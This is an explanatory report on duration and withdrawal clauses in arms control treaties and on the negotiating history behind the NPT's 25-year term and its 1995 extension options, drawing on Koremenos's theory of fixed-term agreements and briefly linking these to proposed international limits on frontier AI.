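# Duration clauses in arms control treaties and the 1995 indefinite extension of the NPT

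## What is a duration clause, and how else can a treaty end?

A duration clause is the article of a treaty that sets how long the treaty stays in force and how the parties can extend that time. Arms control treaties, in which states promise to limit or give up certain weapons, have two main kinds of duration clause. One sets a fixed term, after which the treaty ends unless the parties extend it. The other gives the treaty indefinite duration (treaty texts also say "unlimited duration"), so it has no expiry date but can still end in other ways.

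Two agreements between Washington and Moscow show the difference. New START, the 2010 *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* on strategic arms, capped each side's long-range nuclear forces. Article XIV set a ten-year term and allowed an extension of at most five years. The parties used all five, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated the two countries' ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range. Its Article XV begins, "This Treaty shall be of unlimited duration," in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *INF Treaty Text*. But the treaty ended on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces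 (INF) Treaty*.

The two differ in their default, meaning what happens if the parties decide nothing. New START's limits would expire on a set date unless both parties agreed to extend them, while the INF Treaty's limits would stay in force until a party decided to end them.

The choice of default has recently come up outside arms control, in proposals to limit the development of advanced AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that most of these proposals foresee an end to the limits, but that how to end them has received little attention. Work on that question could draw on a century of arms control cases.

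Fixed terms are common in treaties generally. In *Terminating Treaties*, the legal scholar Helfer (2012) cites a random sample of 146 treaties from the United Nations' published collection. Two-thirds of the sample had a finite duration, and the share ranged from 44 per cent of human rights agreements to nearly 80 per cent of economic ones.

Fixed terms differ in what happens when they end. The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, an early Soviet-American limit on long-range missile launchers, was to last five years "unless replaced earlier by an agreement on more complete measures" (*1972 SALT I*, 1972), and it had no procedure for extension. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear forces, allowed repeated five-year extensions, so the parties could in principle have renewed it forever. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of five powers, ran to 31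 December 1936 and would by default have continued after that unless a party had given two years' notice.

Some duties in a treaty can also last for a different length of time than the treaty itself. New START's numerical caps took effect seven years after the treaty entered into force, so under the original ten-year term they would have applied for only three. The INF Treaty's ban had no end date, but the right to keep inspecting the other side's missile bases lasted 13 years. The INF Treaty also let each side ask the other to open the roofs of certain missile shelters for observation from outside. That right would end when a treaty on strategic arms entered into force, or after three years if that hadn't happened by then.

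### Other ways out

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rules on how treaties end, most of which give way to whatever a treaty itself provides. Under Article 54, a treaty can end, or a party can leave, either as the treaty provides or at any time with the consent of all the parties. Expiry under a duration clause is an example of the first route. The second allows the parties to end a treaty or let one of them leave, whatever its duration clause says, if they all agree.

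Consent can be hard to obtain. Once the United States and Russia had used the extension provided for in New START's text, a longer term would have needed an amendment, and under Article XV amendments must go through the same ratification process as the treaty itself.

A later treaty can also replace an earlier one. Soviet, Russian and American negotiators planned for this in SALT I, START I and New START, each of which would end early if a successor replaced it. New START itself replaced the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which ended under Article XIV of New START on the day the new treaty entered into force. *New START Treaty*, a page by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives that day as 5 February 2011.

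Withdrawal is the act of a single party. The other members of a multilateral treaty stay bound by it, but a bilateral treaty ends when either party leaves, which is why the American withdrawal ended the INF Treaty. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, but they involved only 191 of the 5,416 agreements he examined.

Some treaties have no article on withdrawal. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party to such a treaty may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so, and it must give twelve months' notice. The wording is a compromise. Humphrey Waldock, who reported on the question to the UN's International Law Commission in 1963, had wanted a list of treaty types, and he put disarmament treaties among those that should continue indefinitely. In his view, a state that joined an arms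 control treaty with no exit clause could not lawfully withdraw on its own. The commission could not agree on the list, and scholars still argue about which treaties imply a right to withdraw. Helfer considers it an open question whether the rule also binds states outside the Convention as customary law.

Suspension pauses obligations under a treaty but leaves the treaty formally in force. The Vienna Convention allows it if the treaty provides for it, if all the parties agree, or in response to a breach. In February 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending New START, alleging American non-compliance. The treaty remained in force until it expired three years later.

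A breach can also end a treaty. Under Article 60, if one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may terminate or suspend the treaty. Terminating a treaty with many parties because of a material breach requires the unanimous agreement of the other parties. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. In a statement on the U.S. Department of War's website, American officials called Russia's conduct under the INF Treaty a "material breach", but the United States ended the treaty by giving notice of withdrawal.

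A state has good reason to use an exit clause rather than plead breach. Pleading breach invites an argument about the facts, and the Vienna Convention obliges the state to notify the other parties of its claim and seek a peaceful settlement if any of them objects. To use an exit clause, it only has to follow the clause's terms. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) adds that a state that leaves this way faces different sanctions and reputational damage than one that violates the treaty.

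Finally, a party may invoke changed circumstances to end a treaty. Article 62 allows this only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. International lawyers interpret this ground narrowly, and a state that can use a withdrawal clause seldom needs it.

### The supreme interests clause

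The usual withdrawal article in arms control treaties is called the supreme interests clause. Its wording has barely changed since the 1960s. A party may leave "if it decides" that its supreme interests are in jeopardy because of extraordinary events connected with what the treaty covers.

Those three words let the departing state judge for itself whether the events are extraordinary, whether they bear on the treaty's subject and whether its supreme interests are in danger. No court or council has to agree. Lawyers call this kind of clause self-judging. Other parties can still object afterwards, and Finke notes that many do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

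The notice must normally state the events in question. This is unusual, since most exit clauses in other fields require no reasons, and the typical notice is a stylized letter of two or three paragraphs. But the arms control clause sets no standard for this statement. The requirement's effect is political, because a government has to put a justification on record and other governments can challenge it.

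A state leaving a two-party treaty notifies the other party, while a state leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty notifies all the other parties and the United Nations Security Council. This gives the Council a chance to consider the matter before the withdrawal takes effect.

The notice period is the time between a state's announcement that it is withdrawing and the day it is no longer bound. It was six months in the INF Treaty and three in New START, counted from the day the other side received the notice. Helfer finds that twelve and six months are the most common lengths across treaties of all kinds, so three months is short. During the notice period the state must still meet all its obligations, and it remains answerable afterwards for any breach up to its last day as a party. It can also take back its notice before the period ends, as North Korea did after giving notice under the Non-Proliferation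 Treaty in 1993.

None of these withdrawal clauses has an initial waiting period. The Paris Agreement on climate change barred withdrawal for its first three years, but a party to New START could have given notice in the first week if it was willing to cite extraordinary events. When a treaty allows withdrawal this early, a fixed term sets a maximum duration but no minimum.

Even so, not all security treaties have an exit clause. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* cites a sample of 142 agreements from the political scientists Koremenos and Nau. Of these, 60 per cent had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements did not.

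### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members are non-nuclear states. The text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, commits the non-nuclear states never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection of their civilian nuclear programmes by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, with a claim to help in developing it, and all parties, including the nuclear-weapon states, undertake to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.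 The parties had to hold a conference after five years to review how the treaty was working, and a majority can call further review conferences at five-year intervals. Article X also required a conference after 25 years to decide how long the treaty should last.

### Nine treaties compared

Secondary comparisons of these clauses contain mistakes, so the treaty articles are more reliable. Finke's appendix gives the notice period for withdrawing from the NPT as six months, but Article X sets it at three. The appendix also gives the length of the Washington Naval Treaty as about 14 years in one sentence and 24 in another. An NTI page cites Article V for the right to withdraw from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, but that right is in Article XV.

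| Treaty and article | Signed | Term | Extension rule | Notice period | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, Art. XXIII | 1922 | To 31 December 1936 | Continues automatically until two years after a party gives notice | Two years; ends the treaty for all | Ended 31 December 1936, after Japan's notice |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, Art. IV | 1963 | Unlimited | None needed | Three months | In force |
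| NPT, Art. X | 1968 | 25 years, then a conference | Majority of parties chooses indefinite duration or further fixed period(s) | Three months | In force; indefinite since the decision of 11 May 1995 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, Art. VIII | 1972 | Five years, unless replaced earlier | None | Six months | Expired October 1977 |
| ABM Treaty, Art. XV | 1972 | Unlimited | None needed | Six months | Ended June 2002, on US withdrawal |
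| INF Treaty, Art. XV | 1987 | Unlimited | None needed | Six months | Ended 2 August 2019, on US withdrawal |
| START I, Art. XVII | 1991 | 15 years, unless superseded earlier | Successive five-year periods, by agreement | Six months | Expired December 2009 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), Art. IX | 1996 | Unlimited | None needed | Six months | Never entered into force |
| New START, Art. XIV | 2010 | Ten years, unless superseded earlier | Up to five years, by agreement | Three months | Expired 5 February 2026 |

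Five of the nine treaties included a date, but the dates had different effects. If the parties took no action, SALT I, START I and New START would lapse, while the Washington treaty would continue. Under the NPT, the parties had to choose between two options, both of which kept the treaty in force. Of the four treaties without a date, the CTBT has never entered into force and two ended when the United States withdrew. The fourth is the Partial Test Ban, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. A party can leave it on three months' notice without stating its reasons, but it has been in force for more than sixty years.

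## Why do states put an end date on a restriction?

Most treaties have a fixed term. This is puzzling when the parties want to keep the treaty, since a limit on weapons that is worth having this year may well be worth having in ten years. International relations scholars also commonly hold that a state makes its promises credible by restricting its own future choices. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has studied why states choose fixed terms since her 1999 doctoral dissertation.

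In her explanation, a government signing a treaty has a fair idea of what it expects to gain, but does not know how the gains will be divided later. Under a cap on missile launchers, for instance, one side may learn to put more warheads on each launcher, and then equal numbers of launchers no longer mean equal strength. A cautious government knows it might end up on the losing side of such a change, so it may refuse to sign a permanent treaty even though it would gain on average. A fixed term makes it willing to sign by limiting how long it would have to live with a bad result. At expiry, it can ask for better terms or let the treaty lapse.

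*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) treats a fixed term as insurance. Koremenos predicts that states will use fixed terms more when the future is less certain and when they are more risk-averse, and less when renegotiating at the end of each term is more burdensome. She tested these predictions on a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and reports that they "strongly survive".

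### Learning how an agreement works

An earlier article, *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001), sets out the reasoning behind the insurance argument more fully. It models an agreement whose effects the parties learn only through experience. Its example is a joint research venture between two states that will earn $25 billion in all. Each state invests the same amount and expects $12.5 billion back, but nobody can tell in advance whose industry will make better use of the technology. If one state expected a national income of $1 trillion and it comes out at $1.05 trillion after the venture begins, the state can't tell how much of the extra $50 billion came from the venture and how much from good weather and a large harvest.

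In symbols, the agreement yields a total gain *g*. The parties bargain over the split and expect the first state to get *m* and the second to get *g* − *m*. What they actually receive in period *t* is:

- first state: *Y*₁ₜ = *m* + *e* + *u*₁ₜ
- second state: *Y*₂ₜ = *g* − (*m* + *e*) + *u*₂ₜ

Here *e* is the error in the expected split. It is random and fixed once, when the agreement begins, and one side gains what the other loses from it. The *u* terms are noise from everything else that affects how a state fares, and they change every period. A state sees only its total, *Y*, and has to infer *e* from that.

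The two states can choose no agreement, one agreement lasting two periods, or two one-period agreements with a renegotiation in between. When they renegotiate, they use what they have learned to bring the split back to what they first expected. Renegotiating involves some loss, and so does breaking a two-period agreement halfway through.

Koremenos draws two main predictions from this. Greater uncertainty about the split favours shorter agreements, because there is more to correct and renegotiation is therefore more valuable. Greater noise favours longer ones, because if harvests and recessions obscure the agreement's effects, states learn little in the first period that they could use to renegotiate, and they do better to avoid the effort of renegotiating.

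She also ran the model with numbers. Each state started with 20 per period, the agreement added 8 that they expected to share equally, and both the error and the noise could be −2, 0 or 2. When the error had a 0.3 probability of being −2 and the same probability of being 2, the states preferred one long agreement. As she raised both probabilities towards 0.5, they came to prefer two short agreements. When she held the error constant and raised the noise from zero, they switched from two short agreements to one long one.

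That choice made little difference to expected utility, the model's measure of how well off a state is, allowing for its dislike of risk. Expected utility was about 5.40 to 5.44 under either kind of agreement and 5.1 to 5.2 with no agreement. With these numbers, reaching some agreement mattered at least five times as much as choosing its duration. Different numbers would give a different ratio, but the comparison suggests that a duration clause matters most when a state would otherwise refuse to sign.

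If the model has more than two periods, the states must also decide when to renegotiate. They need a longer first term when conditions are noisier, because learning takes more time. After that, they can agree to an indefinite duration, since the error never changes and they have nothing more to learn about it. The model's main case is the NPT.

Some of the model's assumptions fit arms control badly. Koremenos holds the two sides' bargaining power constant, but she acknowledges that renegotiation would correct less and be worth less if the side that did well also gained bargaining power. Military rivals have reason to expect this, because a treaty that favours one of them changes the balance of forces on which their bargaining power depends. The model also assumes a one-time error. If shocks recur, as they do with prices and exchange rates, she expects a series of fixed terms instead of one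 term followed by permanence.

Another assumption is that the total gain is known. Koremenos notes that relaxing this assumption would strengthen the case for a fixed term, because parties that found an agreement harmful could decline to conclude another. This may be the more important reason to set a term when nobody can yet estimate how much harm a restriction might do.

### Why a shorter promise can be more credible

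An agreement that ends on its planned date has not failed, so a short lifespan does not by itself show that the parties lacked commitment. Some scholars nevertheless use a treaty's lifespan to measure how serious the parties were. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko compared American treaties with executive agreements, which a president concludes without the Senate's treaty procedure. He found that treaties stayed longer on the official list of agreements in force and inferred that they signal a stronger commitment. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, replied that Nyarko had left out the most important variable, how long the parties meant the agreement to last.

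She goes further and argues that a fixed term can make a commitment credible. Her example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and steady coffee prices and relied on importing countries to police them. The quotas also determined voting weights. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted quotas that could change. Permanent quotas would have given the African states a growing reason to cheat or leave. Under a fixed term, every exporter could accept its share for a few years because it could negotiate for a better one when the term ended.

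The parties changed the coffee quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share of exports fell from 39.2 per cent under the 1962 agreement to 30.8 per cent under the 1983 one. Their cooperation lasted about twenty-five years through a series of shorter agreements. Koremenos thinks the limited term probably also helped bring in the United States, which disliked cartels but feared that unstable coffee prices would wreck the economies of its Cold War allies in Latin America. It was therefore willing to depart from free trade temporarily.

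On this argument, a state will keep a promise only as long as keeping it is better than breaking it. Most governments would not keep a promise to accept bad terms forever, and their partners know this. Likewise, in the 2001 model, when the split varies enough, a state with a poor share of the long agreement sometimes breaks it and accepts the penalty.

A lapsed agreement is easier to recover from in coffee than in arms, however. When exporters fail to agree on new quotas, the price drops and they can try again next season. Two nuclear powers without an agreement may each start building weapons that the other feels it has to match, and a later treaty has to deal with the new stockpiles. Superpower arms agreements have often had fixed terms despite this risk, but the coffee record is little help in judging how dangerous a gap between two agreements would be.

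Koremenos also warns that a permanent treaty does not necessarily require much of its members. A state can safely join an indefinite treaty if the text is so vague that the state has to change very little, and she thinks this is true of many human rights treaties the United States has ratified. In her judgement, the coffee agreements required more of the United States than the permanent convention against racial discrimination did. But an indefinite treaty can also be demanding, as the INF Treaty was.

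### Evidence from treaty samples

Koremenos later built a larger dataset for her Continent of International Law project. It contains 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004, drawn at random from the United Nations Treaty Series, and covers the same four fields as her 2005 test. One group of coders judged the problems the states faced and another recorded what the agreements contained, so that knowing a treaty had a fixed term could not influence judgements about how uncertain its subject was. To rate uncertainty as high, a coder had to argue that shocks could shift the gains substantially or that nobody could be sure how the agreement would work. Sixty per cent of the agreements met that standard.

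Most agreements in the sample Koremenos uses in *The Continent of International Law* have a fixed term, including over 80 per cent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. Neither figure can be applied to arms control, where the mix is different. Four of the nine treaties compared above had no end date. Security agreements also differ in how the parties police them. In Koremenos's sample, 63 per cent of disarmament agreements give an intergovernmental organisation a role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. Almost half of economic and human rights agreements contain formal punishments, but far fewer security agreements do. Security agreements therefore depend more on each side's continuing wish to stay in them.

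The link between uncertainty and fixed terms also appears among the 76 agreements in the sample that included the United States. Koremenos found that executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with uncertain subjects and to have a fixed term. The differences were statistically significant even in this small group, but significance doesn't measure how strongly uncertainty affects the choice of a term. Executive agreements in the sample are also more often between two states, and such agreements are usually easier to replace, which may help explain their fixed terms.

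Copelovitch and Putnam (2014) argue in *Design in Context* that theories like Koremenos's leave out "institutional context", meaning the same partners' existing and earlier agreements. If states design treaties deliberately to make cooperation credible, a design that worked once should influence the next one. A fixed term could therefore partly reflect what two governments had signed before, as well as their uncertainty about the future.

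Arms control treaties give this some support. Negotiators have reused the supreme interests clause for decades, and New START kept START I's five-year extension period, though it allowed only one extension and halved the notice period for withdrawal. Negotiators seem to start from past agreements and adjust them. Koremenos's explanation could still be right, but a count of fixed terms overstates how often governments considered a treaty's duration afresh.

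Fixed terms may also help states reach an agreement faster. In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) studied a random sample of agreements on different subjects and found that those without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as fixed-term and other short-term agreements.

The idea behind their test comes from Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, cooperation is easier to sustain because each side has more to lose by cheating. But the terms are also more valuable, so each side has more reason to hold out for a better deal before signing. Koremenos is unconvinced, pointing out that Fearon's results depend on modelling the negotiation as a contest of endurance and disappear in a standard model where the two sides take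 turns making offers.

The statistical result could hold even if that theory is wrong, but it doesn't prove that adding an end date speeds up a negotiation. States may give permanent terms to the subjects that matter most to them, and those subjects would be slow to negotiate anyway. But uncertain subjects tend to get fixed terms and should be harder to settle, which would hide part of any real effect. Bearce and colleagues think negotiators can reach an agreement sooner if they accept one that may not last as long.

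### An illustration in numbers

An invented example shows what an end date achieves and what else could achieve the same thing. States A and B agree to a restriction that is worth 10 to each of them in the first period. In the second period, it is still worth 10 to B, but its value to A is 10 with probability 0.6 and −30 with probability 0.4. The negative value could arise because A turns out to need the banned weapon against a third country. A learns which value applies before the second period begins. A period without the restriction is worth 0 to each state.

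| Arrangement | Expected value to A | Expected value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, no exit | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| One-period term, extended only if A gains | 14.8 | 14.8 | 29.6 |
| The same term, but a fifth of worthwhile extensions fail | 13.84 | 13.84 | 27.68 |
| Permanent, with free withdrawal | 16 | 16 | 32 |

If the restriction is permanent and A has no exit, A gains 10 in the first period and expects to lose 6 in the second (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30), for a total of 4. Suppose instead that the restriction has a fixed term and that negotiating an extension reduces each side's payoff by 2. A agrees to extend only when the restriction is good for A, so each side expects 10 + 0.6 × (10 − 2), or 14.8.

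B would prefer the permanent treaty if A signs it. But if A's bad outcome were −50 instead of −30, A would expect to lose 4 overall from a permanent treaty and would refuse, leaving B with nothing. The fixed term would still give each of them 14.8, because A avoids the bad second period. This is the simplest form of Koremenos's insurance argument.

A right to withdraw protects A equally well. The restriction continues when A gains from it and ends when A would lose, as it does under the term. Each state does better with free withdrawal, at 16, because nobody has to negotiate an extension in the cases where the treaty works. Koremenos herself notes that if states could break agreements without penalty, they would sign for an indefinite period more often and leave when the agreement no longer favored them. The choice between a term and a withdrawal clause therefore mostly affects what happens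 if no state acts, how hard it is to act, and when states have an occasion to bargain.

When a restriction has an end date, the parties have to act to keep it, and they can fail to do so for unrelated reasons, such as an election, a war elsewhere or a trade dispute. Under a permanent treaty, the restriction would stay in place despite such events. If a fifth of the worthwhile extensions fail for such reasons, the value to each side drops to 13.84.

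In practice, a government that withdraws usually has to announce the decision, defend it and live with the reaction. If withdrawing lowers A's payoff by *w*, A's expected value under the permanent treaty is 16 − 0.4*w*. A would then do better with the fixed term if *w* is above 3, or above 5.4 if a fifth of the extensions would fail. If *w* exceeds 30, A will stay in the treaty even in the bad case, so the withdrawal clause gives it no protection.

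An expiry date also brings both sides into negotiations whether or not anything has gone wrong. This can help a state that wants to adjust the terms but would not withdraw over them. Each side can also use its consent to an extension as leverage. If B gains 8 from an extension, A can demand a concession worth up to 8 for agreeing to one, possibly on an unrelated matter. If the treaty suits A, A would also lose 8 by refusing, but B may not know that. A can make similar threats under a permanent treaty, but it has to start the dispute itself.

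Many states combine a fixed term with a withdrawal clause, and the typical agreement in Koremenos's sample has both. The combination makes sense if withdrawal is too drastic a response to ordinary disappointments and expiry comes too late for emergencies. But many security agreements have no withdrawal clause, and expiry may then be the only way for a party to leave without the others' consent.

The example is simplified in several ways. It counts only average gains, so it understates the value of insurance to a state that dislikes risk. It assumes that A knows exactly how the restriction affects it, whereas a government facing the noise Koremenos describes would sometimes end a good treaty or keep a bad one. It also assumes that nobody cheats and that there are only two parties. In a larger treaty, expiry frees every party, while withdrawal may free only the state that leaves. Finally, the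 example assumes that ending the restriction returns both parties to where they began, but a renewed arms race could leave them worse off than they were at the start.

It also leaves out preparation for expiry. A known end date gives each side a reason to finance designs and production lines before the restriction ends, to avoid starting behind. If that cost each of them 3 in the first period, the term would be worth 11.8 instead of 14.8, and even less if each felt threatened by the other's preparations. States can prepare for a withdrawal too, but without a date they don't know when to begin. If only the end date prompted such spending, A would rather have a permanent treaty that cost it 10 to leave than the fixed term.

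## Why was the Non-Proliferation Treaty given a 25-year term?

The United States and the Soviet Union, which drafted most of the NPT, did not want it to have an end date. The American draft of 17 August 1965 would have kept the treaty in force "indefinitely". The Soviet draft of 24 September 1965 took the phrase "unlimited duration" from the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The treaty was still permanent in the identical drafts that the two governments submitted on 24 August 1967 to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a negotiating forum in Geneva that they chaired together. Shaker (2016), a member of Egypt's delegation, wrote the most detailed history of these talks, first published in 1980.

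The US government expected non-nuclear states to resist a permanent treaty that gave the nuclear powers no deadline for halting the arms race, according to an American briefing paper from February 1967 quoted in Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*. The Americans hoped a review conference after five years would satisfy these states, but it did not.

### The objections to permanence

Much of the resistance came from America's allies in Europe. In January 1967, Gunther Diehl, the head of planning at West Germany's foreign ministry, told an American official that he feared the treaty would make it harder for German industry to keep up with modern technology.

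West Germany and Italy also worried about their security, since they had no nuclear weapons and relied on American ones. Bunn (1994), who had been the first general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) and had worked on the treaty, explains that they opposed unlimited duration because their alliance with the United States was not unlimited either. A permanent promise to do without nuclear weapons could outlast the American protection that made it acceptable. According to Nielsen and Simpson (2004), both governments were concerned that NATO might dissolve and wanted to keep open the option of a multilateral force, a proposed NATO fleet with jointly controlled nuclear weapons.

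In a memorandum to the committee in November 1967, Switzerland argued that nuclear science was developing too fast and too unpredictably for anyone to make a commitment without a time limit. The Swiss also argued that non-nuclear states could not bind themselves forever if the nuclear powers failed to limit their arsenals. They wanted a definite term, followed by a conference on renewal. This would serve as insurance, in Koremenos's sense, and would also give nuclear powers that hoped for renewal a reason to disarm.

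Other governments argued for a permanent treaty. Canada thought a treaty with a fixed term might fall apart when the term ended. William Foster, the director of ACDA, told Congress in 1968 that any deadline would give states an incentive to consider going nuclear as soon as it had passed.

### Italy's proposal and the compromise

In October 1967, Italian delegate Roberto Caracciolo warned that a permanent treaty would put future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst. As a middle course, Italy proposed that the treaty last "X years" and then renew for equal terms, except for governments that had given six months' notice that they were leaving. Italy left the number blank so other delegations could say what they preferred.

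Under this plan the treaty would have continued by default, without a conference to renew it. But at the end of each term any state could have left without giving a reason or notifying the Security Council. Italy distinguished this from the supreme interests clause, which covered grave emergencies and might set off a series of withdrawals if used. It also thought the prospect of routine exits would be the best way to induce the nuclear powers to disarm.

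The Americans discussed the idea with the Soviets, who, according to Onderco, refused to let parties leave so easily after the first term. Bunn says that the drafters on both sides rejected it. An easy exit would have let parties bypass the supreme interests clause already in the draft. It would also have been open to Italy and West Germany, which Nielsen and Simpson count among the potential proliferators that the drafters most wanted to sign.

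On 18 January 1968, the two chairmen presented a compromise, which became Article X.2 without further change. Twenty-five years after the treaty entered into force, a conference would decide how much longer it should last. The chairmen kept Italy's idea of successive periods but left out each state's right to leave at the end of a period.

Shaker suggests that the drafters may have settled on 25 years because the nuclear age was itself barely 25 years old, and the next 25 years seemed likely to bring at least as much change. Onderco repeats this as Shaker's explanation, but Shaker offers it only as a possibility. The American delegate said at the time that the treaty had to last long enough to provide a stable foundation for further disarmament measures. That explains why the drafters wanted a long term, but not why they chose 25 years over 20 or 30.

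Several governments thought 25 years was too long. West Germany reportedly preferred five or ten years, and Spain proposed 20. Brazil and India objected that a 25-year term would legitimise the unrestricted growth of the nuclear powers' arsenals. Tanzania regretted that developing countries would stay technologically backward for that long.

In February 1968, Italy resubmitted its amendment, this time specifying 25 years instead of X. Canada replied that a state leaving under the amendment would not take part in the renewal conference or have to explain its decision to the Security Council. The United States said that periodic reviews already provided the flexibility Italy wanted. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, wrote an agitated note to Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, arguing that Washington had accommodated all of Italy's demands. Italy eventually voted for the treaty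 without its amendment.

The allies had therefore won a 25-year term, but it gave each of them much less protection than Italy's plan would have. Under that plan, West Germany could have left on its own after 25 years. Under Article X.2, it would need most of the other parties to want to end the treaty too. Bunn calls this "group withdrawal". If one state's situation worsened while the other members were content, it could leave only under the supreme interests clause.

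### How lawyers read Article X.2

Article X.2 requires one conference to decide whether the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely" or be extended for "an additional fixed period or periods". Dhanapala and Rydell (2005), in *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT*, therefore describe the conference's task as deciding how long to extend the treaty, not whether to extend it. Jayantha Dhanapala presided over the 1995 conference.

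The decision required a majority of all the parties, including those that stayed away. Bunn calculated that if the treaty had 170 members, any option would need 86 votes. If only 80 per cent of them attended, more than 60 per cent of those present would have to agree. With several options to choose from, none might get enough votes.

Bunn and Charles Van Doren studied the drafting history in 1991 and 1992 to find out what the 1995 conference could do. According to Bunn, the drafters gave the parties two ways to end the treaty as a group. They could extend it for a short period in 1995, or extend it for a series of periods and later decline to renew it at the end of one. Neither would end the treaty at the conference itself. Shaker had likewise concluded that the conference apparently had no legal power to terminate the treaty.

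In practice, this was a weak safeguard. Thomas Graham, ACDA's general counsel, wrote in a personal capacity in 1989 in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* that even a one-week extension would be technically acceptable, although it would violate the spirit of the article. Dean Rust, another ACDA official, later told ADST, an association that publishes interviews with American diplomats, that the parties could have extended a failed treaty by a single day. So a majority that wanted to end the treaty could do so, but it would have to agree on a date.

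It was less clear what would happen if no option won a majority. In 1988, India, which had never joined the treaty, and Nigeria, a party to it, said that it would expire in 1995. Graham argued that if the conference reached no decision, the treaty would continue until a majority decided otherwise. He pointed out that no country in the negotiations had argued that it would end after 25 years. Egypt had accepted the compromise in February 1968 on the understanding that the new paragraph could not allow the treaty to end then.

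This is good evidence that the drafters did not intend the treaty to lapse automatically. It is weaker evidence of what they intended in a deadlock, which Article X.2 doesn't mention. The article also uses the word "extended", which suggests a term that would otherwise run out. Graham's reading suited his government, which wanted the treaty to last. A state that wanted to leave could have used the gap in the text to argue that it was no longer bound.

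A majority decision on the NPT's duration would bind even the states that voted against it, because every party agreed to this procedure when it joined. Graham notes that the decision needs no amendment because Article X already authorises it. An amendment would bind only the states that ratified it. Outvoted states could still withdraw under the supreme interests clause, and Bunn warned that a narrow vote for permanence might lead angry losers to do so.

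### Green light, red light and conditional extension

According to the Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), most lawyers thought that if the conference extended the treaty for a single fixed period, the treaty would end when that period did. Bunn explains that Article X.2 mentions only one extension conference, so there is a strong case that a second one would be illegal. If the parties extended the treaty for two years and planned to meet again, they might have no power to extend it further in 1997.

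The plural "periods" seemed to offer a way around this. Bunn reasoned that two consecutive periods of 25 years would be no different from one of 50, and that the drafters were unlikely to have added a word that had no effect. He and Van Doren traced the plural to Italy's proposal for automatic renewals. On their reading, the conference could approve a series of periods and let the parties end the treaty between periods.

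An extension of this kind is called a rolling extension, and Onderco lists two versions. In a "green light" extension, the parties have to vote to continue into each new period, and the treaty lapses if they don't. In a "red light" extension, each new period begins automatically unless the parties vote to stop.

Suppose 170 parties reach the end of a period, and a vote to continue or to stop the treaty needs a majority of all of them. If 80 want to continue, 40 want to stop and 50 are absent or abstain, neither side has the necessary 86 votes. A green-light treaty, which needs a vote to continue, would end even though its supporters outnumber its opponents by two to one, while a red-light treaty, which needs a vote to stop, would continue.

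In 1989, Graham suggested a green-light version, with an unlimited series of 25-year periods, provided the parties met before each one to certify that the treaty was working well. Venezuela later proposed a 25-year extension followed by another conference with the same choices. Some lawyers argued that Article X.2 did not allow Venezuela's plan because it depended on a second extension conference.

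Bunn favoured a red-light version with 25-year periods. He argued that it avoided the legal problem because the 1995 conference would approve all the periods, and a later meeting could only stop the next one from starting. This is a fine distinction, since either kind of meeting would decide whether the treaty survived. But under a red-light extension, the treaty would stay in force even if the parties never held the later meeting or disputed its powers. Non-nuclear states would also keep some leverage, because they could threaten to stop the next renewal.

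A conditional extension would tie the treaty's future to what the nuclear-weapon states did. An early Indonesian version would have required them to conclude specific agreements by set times, leading to the complete elimination of nuclear weapons. Some other governments suggested extending the treaty for only about two years if there was no comprehensive test ban by 1995.

Lawyers disagreed about whether Article X.2 allowed conditions on extending the treaty. Shaker cites the analyst K. Narayana Rao, who thought the plural "periods" made sense only if the conference could set different periods and make them depend on specified situations. Graham thought the conference could decide only the treaty's duration, and that any new substantive condition would require an amendment. Every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty has to approve an amendment, as does every party on the International Atomic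 Energy Agency's board. If Graham was right, the governments a condition was meant to pressure could veto it.

In 1995, some delegates tried to distinguish "structural conditions" from recommendations. The extension would become invalid if a structural condition went unmet. A recommendation could ask for the same disarmament steps, but the treaty would remain in force even if the nuclear powers did not take them.

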